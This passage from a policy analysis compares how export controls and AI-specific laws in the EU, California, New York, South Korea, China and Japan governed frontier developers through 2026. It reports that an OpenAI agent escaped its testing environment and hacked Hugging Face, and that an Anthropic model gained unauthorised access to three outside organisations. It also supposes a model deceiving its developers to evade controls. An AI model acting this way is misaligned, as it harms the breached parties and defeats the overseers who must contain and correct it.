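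In October the threat gained a more permanent place in the White House, at least on paper. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports on an interview that Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gave the day after the first full meeting of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI. Michael is one of its vice chairs and is responsible for the government's relationship with the laboratories and for how they report incidents.

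One White House official had already suggested that the government could use export controls against uncooperative laboratories. Michael agreed in the interview that this would be appropriate, citing past limits on encryption exports. He said the executive branch had many other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department. He also said that Anthropic had come under export controls within two hours of refusing to pull back its model.

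That would have left very little time to examine the evidence or hear a reply. Michael also wrote the March risk memo against Anthropic while negotiating its contract, which the San Francisco court criticised. A laboratory that disagrees with the force about an incident would be dealing with someone who has defended both measures against Anthropic.

As of early December 2026, the force does not seem to have used export controls against a laboratory. The AI case that Michael cited was the June order, which Lutnick issued four months before the force's first full meeting. The Commerce Department would presumably still issue any new licence requirement under the same two provisions, and no court has yet examined their use for this purpose.

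## What the laws that name AI have required

When officials wanted to stop a model in June 2026, the Commerce Department had to stretch export control law because Congress had never passed a statute on frontier AI. By then, the EU, South Korea, Japan, California and New York had passed laws that name AI, and China had binding regulations. Most of these laws and regulations require developers to assess risks, keep records and report accidents.

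| Law | In force | Models or services covered | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Model rules from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | Strictest duties presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> training operations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with most duties only for developers with revenue over $500 million | $1 million per violation |
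| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Similar to California | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | January 2026 | Safety duties from 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| China's generative AI measures | August 2023 | Services offered to the public | Depends on other laws |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act | September 2025 in full | No threshold | None |

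For a developer with $10 billion in annual sales, the maximum fine would be $300 million under the EU's law, $1 million for one violation under California's, and about $20,000 under South Korea's. As of early December 2026, no regulator seems to have publicly fined a frontier developer under the EU, American or Korean laws.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Any developer that offers such a model in the EU, even one based elsewhere, must write technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models that were on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply.

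The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes above 10<sup>25</sup> operations. At 40% of peak speed, a cluster of 20,000 H100s would pass that line in about 15 days, compared with nearly five months for the 10<sup>26</sup> in the AI Diffusion Rule. DeepSeek's V3, at roughly 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, would have stayed below it, though the Commission can designate a smaller model. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold. It must then:

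- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses;
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that come from developing the model;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules;
- protect the model, and the hardware that holds it, with adequate cybersecurity.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply with the EU's AI Act. It gives a developer five days to report a serious security breach, such as a theft of model weights, and two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

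The EU's cybersecurity duty covers a gap in US export controls. The Diffusion Rule's standards would have protected only weights stored abroad, while the EU's duty applies because the developer sells access in Europe, wherever the weights are stored. However, the duty requires "adequate" protection, which is much vaguer than the Diffusion Rule's limits on how much data an interface could send out, and the code exempts models less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

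#### The first enforcement case

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine these developers, evaluate their models and restrict access to a model in the EU. Its first targets are OpenAI and Anthropic. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment over the summer and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which retells a Euronews report, reports that both companies volunteered documents about the incidents, but the Commission's AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring.

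Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that the Commission was still studying the companies' answers and that formal investigations could open that month.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. If the escapes happened during tests of unreleased models, the companies can argue that the Act did not yet apply. The Commission's best answer is that the duty to reduce systemic risks expressly includes risks from development, and that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. An agent that breaks into another company's servers is operating in real-world conditions, whatever its developer intended. The Commission would find the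 exemption much harder to overcome if the developer never meant to sell the model.

So far the Act has made the companies provide more documents and answers than they had volunteered, but there is no sign that the AI Office has made either company change how it tests agents.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and how it secures unreleased model weights. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Such an incident could involve, for example, a weapon of mass destruction or a model that escapes its developer's control. The developer must also publish a report with each new frontier model, and must not make false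 or misleading statements about catastrophic risks.

Other duties are less visible to the public. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours to alert an authority if someone's life is in immediate danger. About every three months, it must send the office a summary of the risks from using its models internally. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

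The largest developers already had frameworks because they had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish them. SB 53 mainly makes those promises enforceable. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing a coding model without the safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI disputed this reading of its framework. Before 2026 such a dispute would have threatened only a developer's reputation, but now California's attorney general can sue.

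SB 53 gives a developer some reason to promise less. It does not set a minimum level of safety, so a company with a vague framework is less likely to violate the law than a company with a precise one. A developer can also change its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

Incident reporting also has a gap, because in most cases an incident counts only if someone has been hurt. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without injury, but only if it does so in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face might not meet either condition. The public will learn little about how developers interpret these definitions until 2027, when the state starts to publish anonymized summaries.

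New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have gone further by barring developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul had that ban removed in negotiations. In December 2025, before she signed the bill, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

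### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. A developer whose model reaches 10<sup>26</sup> operations must identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life, run a system for handling safety incidents and report the results to the science ministry. Large foreign providers must appoint a representative in the country. The ministry can investigate a company and order it to correct a violation, and it mainly fines those that ignore the order. It promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, and officials said at the start that no Korean model had reached the threshold. The law is formally binding, but a leading American laboratory would have risked almost nothing by ignoring it in 2026.

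China's Interim Measures for generative AI go further than the other laws by requiring a step before release. A company that wants to offer the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion must complete a security assessment and file with the internet regulator. Under a 2024 technical standard for these filings, the company must assemble at least 500 questions the model should refuse and show that it refuses at least 95% of them. It must also show that the model doesn't refuse too many ordinary questions. Regulators had registered more than 300 services by March 2025.

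Chinese regulators can also have foreign services blocked for breaking the rules. China's measures therefore let the government keep a model off the market, which other laws naming AI allow only after a longer procedure or not at all. But the measures focus on political content, discrimination, privacy and intellectual property. They exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public, so a laboratory can train a model with dangerous abilities and use it internally without filing anything.

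China is still preparing a broader law. Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, writes that in November China fast-tracked legislation that would cover the full life cycle of AI systems, presumably including training. The planned law does not yet bind developers. Chinese scholars have also circulated their own drafts since 2023.

### Japan moves from advice to orders

Japan's AI Promotion Act relies mainly on companies' voluntary cooperation. In December 2024 a government panel recommended limiting legal rules to problems that companies could not be expected to solve voluntarily, Jiji Press reported. Parliament passed the Act on that basis on 28 May 2025, and it came fully into force on 1 September, according to the Cabinet Office.

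One Asia Lawyers (2026) finds that only one of the 28 articles in Japan's AI Act effectively addresses companies: Article 7, which requires them to cooperate with government measures. Article 16 lets the government collect information, analyse cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and give guidance and advice. The Act contains no penalties. The government added detail in guidelines in December 2025 and in a revised handbook for AI businesses in March 2026.

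#### Why the government wanted more

The government's opinion of this arrangement changed within about a year. In May 2026 the ruling Liberal Democratic Party published a white paper calling for stronger oversight (MLex, *Japan's ruling party proposes stronger AI oversight while promoting innovation*). In June the government published a draft revision of the national AI plan it had adopted six months earlier. According to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, rapid advances in AI prompted the revision, and officials had Claude Mythos and AI-assisted cyberattacks in mind. The Cabinet approved the revised plan on 14 July, according to One Asia Lawyers. On 13 October the party's AI committee questioned Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark about AI-assisted cyberattacks (Akinai, 2026, *LDP's AI Headquarters Hears Anthropic Executive on Cyberattacks*).

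A Cabinet Office working group began to review the Act on 28 October. Its draft outline of 18 November cited some companies' failure to cooperate with government investigations under Article 16 as a reason to change the Act. The existing Act gave officials no means of making those companies answer. Akinai notes that the outline did not identify the companies or the investigations.

#### The November outline

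The Japanese government's AI strategy panel presented the outline of a bill on 27 November. Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) reports that providers of advanced AI services would have to take measures against cyberattacks, and that officials apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. Kyodo (2026), as summarised by the Chinese site IT Home, adds that a provider's model would have to refuse to answer questions about making biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks. The provider would also have to report major accidents and prevent the model from unexpectedly breaking into other companies' servers, as the OpenAI and Anthropic models had done a few months earlier.

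The government would enforce this in steps:

1. If it finds a provider's safeguards inadequate, it recommends improvements.
2. If the provider ignores the recommendation, it issues an order.
3. If the provider disobeys the order, it faces a penalty.

The working group called these "indirect" penalties. A company would commit an offence only by defying the government or failing to report, not by building a dangerous model or having weak safeguards in the first place. The group thought it inappropriate to regulate the development and use of AI as such, and wanted existing laws to keep handling most risks.

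Jiji and Kyodo reported no amounts. Faisal gives a maximum fine of 100 million yen (about $628,000) and up to a year in prison for individuals. He also lists on-site inspections, penalties for false reports and the power to name companies publicly. The working group's draft contained none of these figures, so they could easily change before the government submits a bill, which Faisal expects in the 2027 parliamentary session.

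Coverage would depend on a model's abilities and on how widely people in Japan use it. Services built for one narrow purpose would probably not be covered. Companies that only build on someone else's model would probably not be covered either, because the group preferred to place the main duty on the original developer. If a Japanese bank put Claude into its customer service software, for example, Anthropic would be responsible for preventing the model from helping attackers. The group compared the EU's and California's compute thresholds but did not propose one of its own.

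Japan's outline would cover foreign services on the same terms as domestic ones. SB Intuitions, SoftBank's model developer, had argued that otherwise the burden would fall on domestic companies. But a duty on a company without Japanese assets may be hard to enforce. If DeepSeek ignored an order, Japan might have to make a public example of it or restrict its service, and the outline does not clearly address restricting access.

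#### What the companies asked for

Developers disagreed about how strict the rules should be. Anthropic's Japanese subsidiary told the working group that voluntary efforts were not enough. It supported binding duties for frontier developers, including incident reports and a risk report every six months, and wanted one evaluation and one report to satisfy every country. Google warned against rigid rules and asked the government not to impose pre-release duties. It also wanted incident reporting limited to incidents that had caused serious harm in Japan.

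The group accepted the general request for compatibility with foreign laws. A common report would reduce costs for developers, but it could also leave every country relying on the same incomplete evidence. Google's narrower reporting duty would have a more obvious drawback. If a model broke into a Japanese company's server and did no serious damage, officials would learn about it only if the developer chose to tell them.

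### Washington's voluntary tests

The US federal government still relies on developers' consent. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary process for the government to test frontier models before release. Executive orders direct federal agencies, so a president normally needs authority under a statute to impose duties on a private company. President Biden used the Defense Production Act for this purpose in 2023.

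The June order was formally voluntary, but ten days later the Commerce Department shut down Anthropic's two models. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, then told Congress that developers knew his agency had tools to use if they did not follow the process. A developer can legally decline testing, but it now has good reason to fear a licence requirement. This makes the order's effect difficult to separate from that of export controls.

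Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to replace this arrangement. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These rules would cover training and internal use, which largely fall outside EU law because of its research exemption and outside export controls because of their narrow scope.

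According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies shape regulation to suit themselves. Anthropic has an obvious interest, since it could absorb compliance costs that would ruin a new rival. But Congress could limit the duties to companies with high revenue, as California did, and a compulsory wait would set back the leading laboratory the most. The companies' disagreement in Tokyo also suggests that the largest developers do not all want the same rules.

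Sacks's objection is stronger against a power to block training. Officials would need expert advice to use it, and many of the experts work for the companies they would be regulating. They would also decide which competitors could train their models. That danger already exists under export controls, though, where a cabinet secretary can make such decisions by letter.

### The two kinds of law side by side

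The table applies the four tests to the main measures of both kinds.

| Measure | Binding? | Did conduct change? | Main risk addressed | Could those affected contest it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Economic security laws** | | | | |
| US chip rules, from 2022 | Yes | Nvidia redesigned chips; Chinese developers rented abroad | Rival state gains capability | Comments, mostly after the rules took effect |
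| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | No, never enforced | Some preparation | Rival state; theft of weights | Comments and lobbying |
| Gulf chip licences | Yes | G42 reduced its presence in China | Chips or computing power reach China | Only the parties, in private |
| Japan's computing subsidies | Only for recipients | New clusters for rent | Dependence on foreign suppliers | Companies could decline to apply |
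| US outbound investment rule | Yes | About 100 notifications; abandoned deals unknown | Rival state gains money and know-how | Comments on the rules |
| China's Manus order | Yes | Meta gave up the company | Loss of technology and staff | No appeal |
| US supply-chain exclusion of Anthropic | Yes | Agencies and contractors dropped Claude | Supplier refuses a military use | Two courts, afterwards |
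| US export control order, June 2026 | Yes | Two models offline; stronger safeguards | Misuse, especially by foreign intelligence | A customer sued; no ruling |
| **Laws that name AI** | | | | |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Documents and answers to the AI Office | Systemic risks, including accidents and theft | Hearing before a fine; EU courts |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Published frameworks and reports | Catastrophic misuse and loss of control | Yes, because the state must sue |
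| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Too early | Similar to California | Yes |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Yes, with fines on hold | Little visible change | Accidents, misuse, deceived users | Yes |
| China's generative AI measures | Yes | Tests and filing before launch | Mainly unlawful or political content | Very little |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act | Duty to cooperate, no penalty | Some companies did not cooperate | Harm to people's rights | No order to contest |
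| US executive order, June 2026 | No | Hard to separate from the export control threat | Dangerous capabilities | Developers may decline |

Economic security laws did more on the first two tests. Under them, companies lost sales, a $2 billion acquisition and access to their own products, while most of the laws that name AI changed what developers wrote down. Laws that name AI do better on the other two tests. They usually give a company a hearing or a chance to go before a judge, and they cover dangers that have nothing to do with foreigners.

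The comparison is slightly unfair to the newer laws. By December 2026, the chip rules had been in force for four years, but the EU had been able to fine developers for only four months. The economic security cases are also more dramatic, so the press covers them better than it would a risk assessment that quietly led a developer to delay a feature.

#### One bypass under six laws

The laws' difference in speed is clearest when each is applied to the same event. Suppose a developer releases a model like Fable 5, and within three days outside researchers show that someone could use it to find and exploit software flaws, though nobody has been hurt yet.

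- **US export controls:** The Commerce Department can send a letter that evening. In June Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply.
- **The EU AI Act:** The AI Office can demand information, evaluate the model, and ask the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. It can fine a developer that refuses. This would probably take weeks at least.
- **SB 53:** The bypass probably isn't a reportable incident. The attorney general could sue if the developer had broken its own published framework, but the law gives no official the power to take the model offline.
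- **South Korea's Act:** The ministry could investigate and order a correction if the model was above the threshold.
- **Japan's outline:** The government would recommend, then order, then penalise.
- **China's measures:** The model could not have opened to the public without a filing, and regulators could quickly force it offline.

A slow procedure gives officials the days they need to evaluate a model, and they might discover that several older models can do the same thing, as Anthropic's tests found in June. But if the bypass did unlock a powerful weapon, a few weeks would be far too long. Laws that name AI need an emergency power for this case, preferably one that expires within days unless officials publish evidence or a judge extends it.

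Economic security laws can also let a government decide who may buy chips, but none of the laws that name AI does. A country without a chip industry would gain little from such a power. Although the EU can make a developer explain how it trained a model, it cannot stop a laboratory outside Europe from acquiring the computing power to train one.

#### A model that never leaves the building

Laws that name AI have the advantage over economic security laws when a developer works domestically. Suppose a laboratory in San Francisco trains a model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and uses it only to speed up its own research. The laboratory employs only Americans, exports nothing and sells nothing to the government. It takes no foreign money, so CFIUS has nothing to review. Economic security law would barely apply if the model began to deceive its developers.

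The EU AI Act would not help much either, since the laboratory hasn't put the model on the European market. California's law would apply if the laboratory has revenue of more than $500 million. The laboratory would then have to cover internal use in its framework and send the state regular summaries of the risk. If the model deceived its developers to get around their controls, and this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, the laboratory would have 15 days to report it. The report would inform the state government, but California could not order the laboratory to stop.

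The escaped agents are another example. Export licences, investment reviews and supplier rules were not designed to find out how a laboratory contains its own tests. The AI Office asked about this two months after it got its powers.

Laws that name AI also make exceptions for military and government work, where the supplier laws were used most. The EU and South Korean acts exclude systems used only for military or national security purposes, and California's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. None of these laws would have settled whether the Pentagon could use Claude for autonomous weapons.

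### Objections to the comparison

If governance means general rules that companies can know in advance, a sudden order to one company is not governance. The June order and the Manus decision seem to fall outside this definition, because a developer reading either would struggle to work out what it should do differently. The chip rules fit it, since they set public thresholds and have guided the whole industry for four years. The June order did have a lasting effect, because Anthropic accepted continuing duties to test its models and warn officials. But those duties bind only Anthropic, on terms the government negotiated privately, and its competitors may have promised less.

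Safety duties can probably change conduct to some extent without any visible sanction. Most companies file accounts because the law requires it, and few face a fine. A laboratory that must publish a risk assessment may also find problems while writing it. This effect is hard to show for frontier developers because the leading ones had already written safety frameworks voluntarily. Better evidence would be a company that had no such practice until a law required it. xAI signed the safety chapter of the EU code while rejecting the rest, which suggests such an effect, though signing was optional.

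Third, Japan's Act might still bind companies even though it has no penalties. One Asia Lawyers warn that companies would be mistaken to ignore the Act because it lacks sanctions, since the government's guidelines define responsible conduct in practice. A customer can write the guidelines into a contract, and a judge might consult them when deciding whether a company was careless. Domestic companies that depend on good relations with ministries have further reasons to cooperate. Foreign developers have fewer, and the working group's own account of companies that did not cooperate is strong evidence that the duty to cooperate failed when it mattered. Kyodo reported that the government wanted to be able to act against companies that refuse to talk after a problem.

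### Did the emergency orders prompt new laws?

The dates mostly rule out the June 2026 shutdown as the reason governments wrote laws that name AI. The EU, South Korea and California had passed theirs before 2026, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. The EU had also set the date for its new enforcement powers two years before the shutdown.

Japan's amendment and the American order are better explained by a common cause, the arrival of models that are very good at hacking, than by the order prompting the amendment. Japan is the best candidate for a country that reacted to the order, because its government changed course after the order cut off its companies in June, but the ruling party's white paper had already come out in May. The working group justified its outline by citing the growing danger of AI-assisted attacks, models that behave unexpectedly, foreign legislation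 and companies that would not cooperate. It did not propose anything to protect Japanese customers from another sudden shutdown, which a government responding to the order would surely have considered. Kyodo's report mentioned protecting Japanese users only as a question for later, if American developers came under the rules.

The same is true of Amodei's proposals. He had argued for a power to block dangerous models earlier in June, before Lutnick's letter. The letter may have made the idea more attractive to other companies because they could now see the alternative, but the progress of AI itself also gave Altman, Hassabis and Musk reason to worry when they backed his call for a slowdown in September.

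On 12 June, American officials who had heard about a bypass wanted Fable 5 off the market. Their executive order of ten days earlier gave them no power to require this, and Sacks described the export controls as a last resort. If a statute had let them suspend a model for a few days while experts tested it, they would not have needed to argue that a Canadian programmer's question to Fable 5 was an export.
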